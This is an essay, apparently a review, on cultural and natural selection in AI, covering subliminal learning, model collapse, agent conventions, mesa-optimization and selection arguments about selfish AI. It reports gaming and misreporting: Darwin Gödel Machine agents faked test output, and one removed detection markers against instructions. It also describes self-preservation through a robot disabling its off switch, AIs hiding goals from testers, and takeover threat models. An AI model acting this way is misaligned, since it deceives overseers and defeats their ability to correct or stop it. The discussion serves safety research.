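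Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the conclusion that adapters cause the effect. When they tuned the size of the training step separately for each rank, the effect no longer peaked at middle ranks but grew stronger as the adapter restricted the student more tightly. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter chose cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights free to change. Other ways of keeping a student close to its starting point also strengthened the transfer, and full fine-tuning could pass on the preference given vastly more data. Feng and colleagues also saw weak transfer between different base models, so a shared starting point may help greatly without being strictly required.

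Subliminal learning has no good counterpart in nature. A trait passes through a model's outputs, as in culture, but it passes well only between closely related models, as genes pass between relatives. If a student model is closely related to its teacher, developers who review the teacher's outputs and delete everything objectionable may not have done enough to stop the student from picking up unwanted traits.

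### Model collapse

Models trained on other models' outputs can also lose information. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated this for several generations. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The researchers called this decline model collapse.

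When AI models learn from text generated by earlier models, rare information tends to disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions some unusual fact, and the next model learns from 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the fact is gone, later generations have nowhere to learn it from. This process, called drift, can also remove a rare but useful gene variant from a small population. Models also add errors because they cannot perfectly represent the text they learn from, and these errors accumulate over generations.

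However, a developer need not throw the old data away. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in each round, performance declined only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues took this further in another 2024 paper, and worked out the mathematics for a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation learns only from the output of the one before, the extra error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so that after ten it is ten times as large. If each generation instead learns from the original data and all the output since, new output makes up a half of the data in the second generation, a third in the third, and so on. Its contribution to the squared error shrinks accordingly, and the total is proportional to

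1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

After ten generations this sum is about 1.55, and it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64). Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly. They got worse when new data replaced the old, but held steady when the new data was added to the old.

Collapse can therefore be avoided by returning to older text, much as a scribe can restore lines lost in repeated copying by consulting an older manuscript. Animals cannot consult their great-grandparents' genes in this way. But old text preserves only what people knew when they wrote it. To learn about later events, a model needs new human writing, or at least some way to tell which recent text is accurate.

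### Conventions among language models

Models can also influence one another without training. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had copies of a language model play a naming game. In each round, two agents from a population of 24 each picked a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw a record of its own last five rounds, and its instructions did not mention a wider population.

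With three of the four models, all the agents were using the same letter within about fifteen rounds. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. Some letters became the shared choice far more often than others, even with models whose agents showed no significant preference when they had no past rounds to go on.

A version with only two letters, Q and M, shows how this can happen. On its first move, an agent running Meta's Llama 3.1 chose almost evenly, picking M 50.8% of the time. After a match it nearly always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched to its partner's. If agents followed this rule exactly, the shares of Q and M would never change, because a mismatched pair would swap letters. But on the third move, agents that had failed twice favored M. Those that had just played Q and met M switched to M 85% of the time,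 while those that had just played M and met Q switched to Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the eight possible histories, M's share rose to 56%. Agents playing M were then more likely to match, and M eventually took over. Nobody had decided that M should win, and testing a single agent at the start would not have revealed that it would.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that language models' training data includes descriptions of the naming game. A model that recognises the game may be reproducing a known result, and the experiment cannot distinguish this from forming a new convention. Ashery and colleagues replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that recognising a game does not prove a model relies on what it recalls, and that the strength and direction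 of the collective bias differ between models. The objection weakens any claim that the agents invented coordination, since they could have learned to copy a partner from human writing, but articles about the game could not have taught them to prefer M to Q.

Adding enough agents that always used the other letter could also overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2%, a single agent in a population of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already the convention. In experiments with people, the share has been about 25%.

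This is cultural inheritance by horizontal transmission, and it fits the definition of culture as information acquired from members of one's own species, if copies of one model count as a species. It is also very fragile, because the convention exists only in the record of the last five rounds. An agent whose record is wiped has an even chance of saying Q.

### Agents on a social network

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a less artificial setting than a naming game, in which agents have nothing else to do. By February it had more than two million agents, which post, comment and vote in forums on different topics. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examined whether the agents changed through contact with one another. The researchers divided each agent's posts into batches of ten and checked whether the next batch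 was closer in meaning or wording to the posts that had received the most votes. It was no closer than when they shuffled the votes at random. They also compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards, and found no movement toward that post. No agents stayed influential for long, and when the researchers asked about influential members, the agents tended to make them up.

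Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents on the same site for a month and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They report that agents respond strongly to social rewards, and adopt and enforce the norms of particular communities. Both studies could be right about norms, because an agent may copy the style of a forum's posts while it is there and drop it elsewhere, so that its posts as a whole do not change. The two studies' findings on rewards conflict. The comparison with shuffled votes is a good reason to take the negative result seriously, although that result covers only the first weeks of a new site.

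Moltbook is also poor evidence about what agents do when left to themselves. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with an access key could post as any registered agent. Some screenshots that made headlines came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never been on the site. A few people could therefore have produced what looked like a custom among the agents.

### Machine culture

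One interpretation of all this gives people a continuing role. In a 2023 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Levin Brinkmann and colleagues, including Maxime Derex of the wheel experiment, used the term "machine culture" for culture that machines generate or pass on. They argued that machines now take part in variation, transmission and selection, the three processes of cultural evolution. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) develops the same idea. An image generator produces variation when it proposes hundreds of avocado-shaped chairs in seconds. A chatbot transmits culture when it explains something to millions of people, and a program performs selection when it determines what appears on someone's screen. People also select what machines produce, because their ratings of a model's answers during fine-tuning determine which behaviours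 the model keeps.

The game of Go provides good evidence that machines can change a human tradition. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier program from the makers of AlphaZero, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in one game astonished experts. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. After such programs appeared, players made better moves and more new ones, and not only by memorising the programs' openings.

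The machine culture thesis is well supported because it is modest. Current AI can write text and influence who reads it, which a printing press cannot do. But people are still among those who learn from AI, and often among those who judge what it produces. AlphaGo's moves, for example, entered human Go because people studied them and found that they won.

### A third replicator

In articles published in 2009 and 2010, the psychologist Susan Blackmore suggested that a third replicator was emerging, after genes and memes. It consists of digital information that machines copy, vary and select without us. She called its units "temes", short for technological memes. Her examples included programs that combined old texts into new essays and search engines that selected which pages to show.

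Computers meet the copying condition, at least mechanically, because no person needs to understand or even see what they copy. But someone usually decides to make the copy and pays for the machine that holds it. Tests in which AI systems copied themselves raise separate questions.

There is much better evidence that machines produce variation now than when Blackmore wrote. Language models produce new text, programs and training data, and a student model can differ from its teacher in ways nobody planned. But developers still make most of the large changes between models.

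Her case is weakest on selection. Models do filter training data and judge one another's answers, as Feng and colleagues note, but developers set the standard and decide whether to use the result. A dog breeder who hires an assistant to pick puppies according to a written standard still does the selecting, as long as the breeder looks at the puppies. Subliminal learning makes this condition harder to satisfy, because a teacher model's output can meet the standard and still carry a trait that nobody selected and no reader would notice.

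In the naming game, agents copied letters from one another, and M displaced Q although nobody wanted it to. The agents couldn't introduce new letters because the researchers had fixed the list. On Moltbook, new phrases appear every day, but Li and colleagues found no sign that agents take up the wording of the posts they comment on. No one has yet shown a population of AI systems that both produces new variants and copies them for long without people to keep it running.

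## Whether training a model is a kind of evolution

People compared training machines with evolution before they knew how to train them. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write an adult mind by hand. He suggested writing a program like a child's mind instead, and teaching it. He did not expect the first child program to be right, so an experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing matched the structure of the child machine with hereditary material, changes to it with mutation, and the experimenter's judgement with natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to correct it.

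Turing compared the search for a good child program to evolution and treated the teaching separately. Engineers building a language model do something like Turing's search when they choose the network's structure and training procedure, often after trying several. The automatic adjustment of the weights corresponds to the teaching. The claim that this adjustment is itself a kind of evolution needs a further argument, and the best one available is mathematical.

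### Two rules for climbing a hill

The usual procedure for adjusting weights is gradient descent. A number called the loss, L, measures the network's error. For every weight, the computer works out how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If θ is the list of weights and ∇L the list of slopes, the change is

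Δθ = −η ∇L,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

In the 1970s the biologist Russell Lande derived a similar rule for populations. It applies to traits that vary by degree, such as height. If z̄ is the list of the traits' averages, one generation of selection changes them by

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄.

Here W̄ is the population's mean fitness and ln is the natural logarithm, so ∇ ln W̄ lists how steeply the logarithm of mean fitness rises with each trait's average. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013) explain in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* that this list points in the direction of steepest ascent. G is a table of each trait's genetic variance and each pair's covariance, which measures how far the two traits are inherited together. The two rules would be the same if every variance in G were η, every covariance were zero, and the loss were minus the logarithm of mean fitness.

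The covariances make a visible difference. Suppose that birds with deeper beaks leave more young, while the width of the beak makes no difference, so that the slopes are (1, 0). Let both variances be 1 and the covariance 0.5. The average depth then changes by 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, and the average width by 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.5. Beaks get wider although nothing favoured wide beaks, because some of the genes that make a beak deep also make it wide. (Real changes are much smaller. Kopp and Matuszewski think that populations can seldom sustain more than a tenth of a standard deviation per generation.)

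Such side effects can be large. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2017) describes Stevan Arnold's work on garter snakes in California, where inland snakes have about 16 more vertebrae in the body and 10 more in the tail than coastal ones. Arnold estimated the table G from about 1,000 young of 100 mothers and calculated what selection would have produced these differences. By his estimate, 49% of the difference in tail vertebrae came from selection on body vertebrae. The calculation assumes that G stayed constant and that selection, not drift, drove the populations apart.

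Side effects can also mislead an observer about what selection favours. Holsinger's other example is 94 bugs from the shore of Lake Michigan, 39 of which had survived a storm. The survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes than the dead, but among bugs whose other measurements were alike, a larger thorax improved the chance of survival. Large thoraxes usually came with large wings, which were a serious disadvantage.

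In neural networks, side effects arise instead because many abilities use the same weights. Let a be the list of slopes showing how one ability rises with each weight, and b the list for a second ability. A small training step that improves the first ability moves the weights by ηa, where η sets the size of the step. This raises the first ability by η(a·a) and the second by η(a·b). If both lists have length 1 and lie at an angle of 60 degrees, a·b is 0.5, so the second ability rises half as much as the first, just as the width of the beak did. If a·b is negative, training one ability damages the other. Side effects can spread far, as in the model that became broadly malicious after training on insecure code. This part of the comparison with evolution is useful in practice because it means developers cannot predict everything training will change from what it rewards.

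### One network and no offspring

In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) fits both rules into a single formula. Change equals a force (the slopes) multiplied by a metric (how much movement each direction allows), plus a bias and noise. In natural selection the metric is whatever table of variances the population has, whereas an algorithm's designer chooses the metric. Frank presents the formula as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis. It also covers Newton's method for finding the top of a curve and Bayes's rule for revising beliefs, so the fact that it covers training does not show that training is evolution.

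Frank starts from an equation by the population geneticist George Price, which helps to locate the difference:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ).

Here θ is a trait and w is relative fitness. The first term is the change that happens because individuals with certain values leave more copies than others. The second is the average change in the values, weighted by fitness. Training one network involves only one individual, so there are no differences in fitness and the first term is zero. All the change falls in the second term, which also covers traits acquired during life, such as a blacksmith's strong arms. Frank derives gradient descent by letting a population contract around its average and then replacing the vanishing variances with another metric, which is valid mathematics but leaves no population.

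Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, applies a stricter test and asks when a training run would be a faithful simulation of evolution. The starting point is a large population that reproduces without sex, divided into small groups. A network's weights stand for the average of one group, and the group's table of variances, V, does the work of the learning rate. For the groups to add up to the right total, each average must also wander at random, with a variance of approximately

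μ²I − (V_next − V_now),

where μ² is the variance that mutation adds in each generation and I means that it adds the same amount in every direction. If V stays constant, the random wandering is equal to mutation. With noise of this kind, ordinary gradient descent and several of its refinements pass the test, while Adam, a very widely used refinement, needs a change to its momentum term. The proof corrects the common belief that evolution never follows a slope. But developers do not normally add this noise. The noise in their training comes mainly from showing the network a random batch of data at each step, so the result is about what training could simulate after a modification.

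Training can also be compared to evolution more loosely, without a population of networks. Erden (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, treats the random starting weights as a pool of variation and gradient descent as the process that amplifies the useful ones. On this account, no new variation appears later, so training is one long round of selection rather than a series. That makes training more like the sorting of the early solar system than the evolution of wolves. The account also understates what gradient descent can do, because it moves weights to values that none of them had at the start.

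Training also has a target, the loss function, which developers write and which stays the same until they change it. Natural selection has no such target. Futuyma (2004), in *The Nature of Natural Selection*, describes it as no more than a statistical difference in reproductive success. The traits that succeed also change as the climate shifts and competitors adapt.

Training and natural selection also differ in how much information each trial provides. Gradient descent computes a separate slope for each of billions of weights at every step, while an animal's death doesn't show which gene was at fault. Turing noticed a similar limit in teaching by reward and punishment, which can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection in this respect, because a model may write a long answer and receive a single score.

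Finally, evolution and training produce different things. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it would fit into less than 800 megabytes. The larger version of Llama 3 takes up about 180 times as much. A brain has far more connections than the genome could list, so the genome can only guide the growth of a brain that then learns for itself. What the brain learns does not enter the genes, whereas a model's weights contain the results of its learning and can be copied.

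### The argument from contraception

Despite these differences, evolution supplies one of the best-known arguments that AI could go wrong. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask what happens when training produces a network that searches for ways to reach a goal. They call the training procedure the base optimizer and the resulting network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they take to mean "below". The network's goal may differ from the one the developers rewarded. In their example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent could learn to look for either doors or red things and get the same score. If it has learned to look for red things and later meets blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it could navigate skilfully to the red objects instead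 of the doors.

The evolutionary version of the argument runs as follows:

1. Selection favoured those of our ancestors who left more descendants.
2. It produced brains that can plan, but what people want is mostly things that used to accompany reproduction, such as sex, sweet food, status and affection.
3. When people invented contraception, they could have one of these things without reproducing, and many chose to.
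4. Gradient descent likewise favours whatever scores well in training, and it might produce a system that wants things that merely accompanied high scores.
5. In new circumstances such a system might pursue those things, competently, at the expense of what its developers intended.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the second point in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, an essay on human taste. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat led people to scarce calories, and now it leads them to ice cream. Another essay in the same collection, Read the Sequences, explains why a brain would have such likings. An animal can easily find out which food tastes good, but it cannot work out that eating fat in autumn will help it survive the winter and mate in spring.

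Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to the objection that many people do want children in *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that hardly anyone tries to have as many children as possible, and that sperm banks have to pay donors, whereas a man who cared about spreading his genes would pay the bank. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecules and prevents every illness without changing the child's personality. They expect that most parents would eventually accept it, which would show that parents care about their children and not about their genes. By analogy, an AI that cared about something resembling kindness might find a substitute for it that people would consider worthless.

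The thought experiment is persuasive about genes, but it supports the conclusion about AI less well than it seems to. Parents who accepted the treatment would still love and care for their children. If an AI cared about people as parents care about their children, it would be harmless for it not to care about the loss function. The danger is that an AI might care about the wrong things, and contraception shows that this can happen, but not how often. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they rest their case on other arguments.

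*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution has no goals, so people cannot have departed from them. This is right about the wording, but the essay concedes that one can restate the argument with reproduction in place of a loss function. Because nobody directs evolution, nobody was checking what early humans would do if sex and reproduction were separated. The developers of the maze agent could add blue doors to its training, or test it on them before release. But they can do this only for differences they think of, and a system that acts in the world will meet others.

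### What corresponds to evolution

Steven Byrnes raises a more specific objection in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as versatile as a person. The essay distinguishes an inner algorithm, such as a program that plays Pac-Man, from an outer algorithm that edits it. In humans, evolution is the outer algorithm and the brain is the inner one, but the brain is itself a learning algorithm that acquires most of its knowledge during life. Byrnes expected people to write AI's learning algorithm themselves, as they had written the existing ones. On that view, programmers take the place of evolution and training takes the place of a person's lifetime of learning, much as in Turing's scheme.

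On this view, evolution supplied people with rewards such as pleasure, and people who use contraception have learned within their own lives how to get those rewards without having children. The matching failure in AI would be a reward that developers designed without foreseeing how a capable system could obtain it. Contraception is therefore still a warning about AI, but primarily about the choice of reward. There is also some evidence for the other kind of failure within a single life. Most people refuse heroin even though they know it would be intensely rewarding, so a brain that learns from rewards does not necessarily come to want as much reward as possible.

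Byrnes's forecast about who writes learning algorithms has held up only partly. People still write most of the algorithms that developers use, but in 2023 researchers at Google published Lion, a rule for adjusting weights that a program had found by evolutionary search.

Some researchers also use evolution as evidence for what they call a sharp left turn, a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that its developers cannot keep up with. Human abilities grew enormously in a few thousand years with little genetic change, and these researchers predict something similar during a training run. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope replies that the human jump had a cause peculiar to evolution. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of this learning is lost when it dies. Humans began to pass their learning on through culture, and it accumulated.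 Gradient descent stores what a model learns directly in the weights, so there is no comparable loss to overcome.

Critics answered that other animals also pass on some of what they learn, so the loss of knowledge between generations was never complete before humans and cannot explain everything. They also objected that hardly any precedent would be left if a known cause were enough to disqualify one. The second objection misses Pope's point, since knowing the cause lets us check whether it is present in the new case. It is mostly absent from training but partly present in agents at work, which lose most of what they find out. If developers found a good way to keep that knowledge and share it between millions of copies, the human precedent would become more relevant than Pope allowed. This has little bearing on the contraception example, which is about the goals systems have rather than how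 fast they improve.

### Programs that breed programs

Some AI systems do contain a population. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by the following cycle:

1. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that scores any version automatically.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from a database of earlier versions and puts it into a prompt, together with other good versions and their scores.
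3. Language models from Google's Gemini family read the prompt and propose edits to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs and scores the edited program.
5. Promising versions go into the database, which also keeps a variety of designs, and the cycle starts again.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, needs 49. Because the new method also works on tables whose entries are themselves tables, the saving compounds. After ten levels, with tables of about a million rows, it needs (48/49)¹⁰, or about 81%, as many multiplications as the old one. DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. When the researchers removed the database and had the models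 work from the initial program every time, the results got worse, so the accumulation of earlier improvements contributed to the results.

AlphaEvolve meets Lewontin's conditions. Its programs vary, some leave more descendants than others, and a child keeps most of its parent's code. But the variation is guided, because a language model trained on a great deal of human-written code proposes the edits. AlphaEvolve often needs only thousands of proposals, far fewer than Arthur and Polak's random search needed for an eight-digit adder, a much easier problem. The user also guides the selection by writing the evaluator. In a study of 67 mathematical problems later in 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and two colleagues found that the system sometimes exploited loopholes in an evaluator instead of solving the problem.

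AlphaEvolve evolves programs that solve a user's problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI described in 2025, evolves coding agents that edit their own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a machine that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never available, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead. The system starts with an archive containing one simple agent. At each step, it chooses a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children. A language model suggests an improvement based on records of the parent's failures, and the parent writes it into a copy of its own code. If the copy can still edit code, the system tests it on programming tasks and adds it to the archive.

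Over 80 steps, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The agents had acquired better tools for editing files and had begun making several attempts and choosing among them. When the researchers kept only the latest version instead of the whole archive, the score reached just 23%. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their own parents, and a search that discarded them would have ended its lineage. The program around the underlying language model evolved, while the model's weights stayed the same.

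The experiment also produced a small version of the red-door problem. Some agents wrote text that looked like the output of tests they had never run. The researchers used special markers in the agents' records to detect and score this, and selected for agents that improved the score. One agent removed the markers, despite instructions not to, and so got a perfect score without becoming more honest.

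In the later *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (October 2025), Wenyi Wang and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, chose parents by the performance of whole lines of descent, because they had observed that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang and colleagues also let agents rewrite the procedure that produces the rewrites, which had been fixed in the earlier machine. The experimenters still decided which tasks to score and how many generations to run.

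## Whether selection among AI systems would make them selfish

A wolf defends its food and fights its rivals because wolves that did so left more offspring. AI systems have no such ancestors, which the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun found reassuring. They argued in a 2019 essay for *Scientific American* that because machines never had to evolve, they never acquired a survival instinct or the urge to dominate that some social animals have. They wrote that intelligence does not produce that urge by itself, any more than horns do. *Instrumental succession* similarly argues that natural selection shaped the human mind to serve reproduction, whereas engineers built AI, so people who expect AI to behave like an organism are probably projecting.

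Critics reply that a machine can have reasons to survive without an instinct for it, and that AI systems are under selection after all.

### Survival as a means to other ends

AI systems with very different goals can have reasons to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated it by saying that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. Boudry and Friederich quote another computer scientist, Steve Omohundro, who predicted in 2008 that AIs would have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless people deliberately built them otherwise.

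Suppose that a robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee, and that someone will switch it off on the way with probability s. The robot can disable its switch first, which reduces its reward by a small amount c. Its expected reward is 1 − s if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − c if it disables the switch. A robot that maximises its expected reward therefore disables the switch whenever c is less than s. For example, if the probability of being switched off is 5% and c is 0.01, disabling the switch raises the expected reward from 0.95 to 0.99. The robot does this only because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off, not because it fears death.

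Russell used an example of this kind against LeCun in an online debate that followed the essay. LeCun answered that competent designers would build safeguards into the objective. Such a safeguard is easy to build for the switch, since a penalty of 1 for touching it outweighs anything the robot could gain. But the robot could also lock the door or hide, and the designers would have to anticipate every such action.

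Maarten Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), objects that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. A chess program, for example, defends its king relentlessly but does nothing to stop its owner from turning off the computer, because it can only consider moves on the board. The argument for instrumental convergence applies only to systems that can represent their own off switch and act to protect themselves from it. Selection doesn't depend on this ability, because a system that happens to be hard to switch off will last longer whether or not it understands why that is useful.

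### Hendrycks's argument from selection

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the fullest version of the argument that selection will make AI dangerous:

1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ from one another.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy them, modify them or reuse their data and methods.
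3. Some kinds of agent will spread faster than others.
4. Competition between companies and between countries will be strong enough for this selection to outweigh efforts to make AI safe.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the circumstances in which it favours altruism will not hold between AIs and humans.
6. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish, which could be catastrophic once they are more capable than people.

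The first three premises are Lewontin's conditions, and AI models clearly meet them. Hendrycks infers that selection among AIs is certain and that only its intensity is in doubt. He expects it to be intense if AIs change quickly, if there are many different ones, or if their makers compete hard.

To show how competition could undermine safety, he imagines one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things the first can't. He also compares an agent that is easy to switch off with one that a firm has built into its daily operations. The firm is more likely to keep the second because it depends on it. As historical evidence, he argues that developers gave up transparency to get stronger chess programs. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion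 in 1997, followed rules that people could read. AlphaZero plays much better, but nobody can read its strategy from its weights.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a biologist's sense. Behaviour is selfish if it helps to spread an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, and it does not have to be intentional. Male lions, for example, know nothing about genes, but they often kill cubs that other males have fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. By one estimate, this accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. By the same standard, an AI behaves selfishly if it does a job so well that people lose theirs, even if it doesn't know what a person is. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, also counts it as selfish when AIs help people to build successors that are more intelligent but harder to understand.

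Natural selection has also produced vampire bats that feed hungry members of their group, so Hendrycks needs to explain why AIs would not treat us in the same way. One reason animals help is that others return the favour. This pays if

pb > c,

where c is the cost of helping, b is the value of the favour in return, and p is the probability of getting it. As AIs become more capable, he argues, people will have less and less to offer them, so b will approach zero, and then no probability is high enough. Animals also help relatives, which pays if

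rb > c,

where b is now the benefit to the relative and r is how closely the two are related (one half for full siblings). Two copies of a model are as closely related as anything can be, while a model and a person are not related at all. Kin selection would therefore lead AIs to help one another, possibly against us. Hendrycks thinks that selection between groups would do the same, because groups made up only of AIs would beat mixed groups as soon as the humans stopped contributing.

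He accepts that AIs might reason their way to morality, but this would protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. He doesn't think anyone should risk the future on all three being true. A utilitarian AI, for example, might conclude that it could produce more happiness by using our space and energy for other minds.

People's value to AIs depends on what people own as well as on their abilities, but the argument about favours is based only on abilities. As long as people own the data centres and decide which models run in them, a model gets copied by pleasing people, even if it is much cleverer than they are.

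### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. His premises require only those conditions, but his conclusion follows only if selection is blind, as it is among wolves. Blind selection usually favours selfishness because animals that secure food and avoid danger leave more young, whereas breeders select for whatever traits they want.

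Dogs are their main example. For generations people killed dogs that attacked them, or at least kept those dogs from breeding, and most breeds are now fairly gentle and obedient. Domestication depends on human control over reproduction, so house cats are at best partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Animals that regain control of their reproduction have gone feral.

Present AI systems are domesticated in this sense because developers decide which ones to build, release and copy. That does not make them safe, since people bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI for how well it kills.

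Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection. In an appendix he says he ignores the distinction between artificial and natural selection because competition leaves the people who select with little freedom. If a company must choose the most profitable system or go out of business, it makes little difference that a person makes the choice. He writes that on this view "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Butler's mill owner, who picks every engine but cannot do without engines, is in the same position. Still, we cannot infer what competition rewards from the fact that companies have little freedom, since a company that has to please cautious customers will be forced to make cautious products.

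Aviation is Boudry and Friederich's best example of this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988, the exposed security failures led to costly settlements and helped bankrupt the company. Boudry and Friederich add that nuclear power has become one of the safest sources of energy, although critics once predicted that competition would lower its standards.

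Both industries had features that AI may lack. A plane crash is easy to see, and much of the cost falls on the airline. Cigarettes, by contrast, took decades to kill smokers, and tobacco companies competed for most of the twentieth century without making cigarettes safe. The nuclear example also fits Hendrycks's view better than it first appears to. Boudry and Friederich report that some analysts blame strict regulation for holding the industry back, and Hendrycks worries that countries racing to develop AI would refuse to be held back in this way. The examples show that competition is compatible with safety if customers, courts or regulators punish unsafe products. It is not yet clear how far they will do so for AI.

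Boudry and Friederich discuss two differences. The first is that AI has so many uses that regulators will find it hard to list the ways it can fail, whereas a reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways. They reply that many uses also mean many tests, none of which rewards selfishness. The second is that developers do not understand how their models work. But for most of history breeders did not understand heredity either, and they still got much of what they wanted, along with some bad surprises. In 1970 breeders in the United States had to withdraw the Lenape potato, which made excellent crisps, because it contained too much of a natural poison.

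The engineer Eric Drexler has pointed out that selection among animals favours those that survive and reproduce, whereas developers and customers select AI systems for the work they do. When a company trains its next model from random weights, it keeps its data and methods but not the old model. If the old model was good at protecting its own weights, that skill did not make the company any more likely to reuse its methods. The skill could still be passed on if developers trained later models on the old one's outputs.

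Boudry and Friederich concede to Hendrycks that if control failed, and AIs copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time over many generations, they would probably come to resist being switched off. The two philosophers add that very intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution, in which case selection would not be blind. Planned evolution could still harm people if the AIs planned for their own benefit. It would also require the AIs to coordinate. If many of them improved themselves separately, none would control which of them won, even though each guided its own changes.

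They also concede that a system that understood its situation could hide selfish motives during testing. They worry that this makes the argument circular, since only a system that is already selfish has such motives to hide, and they say nobody has given a compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over generations without developers noticing. The circularity is fairly easy to avoid, however, because training can give a system an unintended goal without any competition between systems, as it did with the agent that learned to look for red things instead of doors. Selection would then only need to favour the systems that hid that goal best.

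### Parasites inside a computer

Some experiments have let programs compete without a breeder. The best known is Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray wrote in 1990. *The Artificial Life Lesson* describes it as a simulated computer with a set of about thirty instructions, which Ray chose so that most programs would still run after a random change. He started it with one 80-instruction program that only copied itself into free memory. Every program got short turns on the processor, and when memory filled up, a procedure called the reaper deleted some of them.

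Within hours there were descendants only 45 instructions long. Shorter programs have less to copy. If two programs get equal turns and copying time is proportional to length, a 45-instruction program makes nearly 1.8 copies for every one that the 80-instruction original makes. Some programs had become short by losing their copying instructions, and these parasites reproduced by running a neighbour's. Their hosts evolved resistance, and then hyperparasites appeared, which seized the processor time of any parasite that tried to use them and spent it copying themselves.

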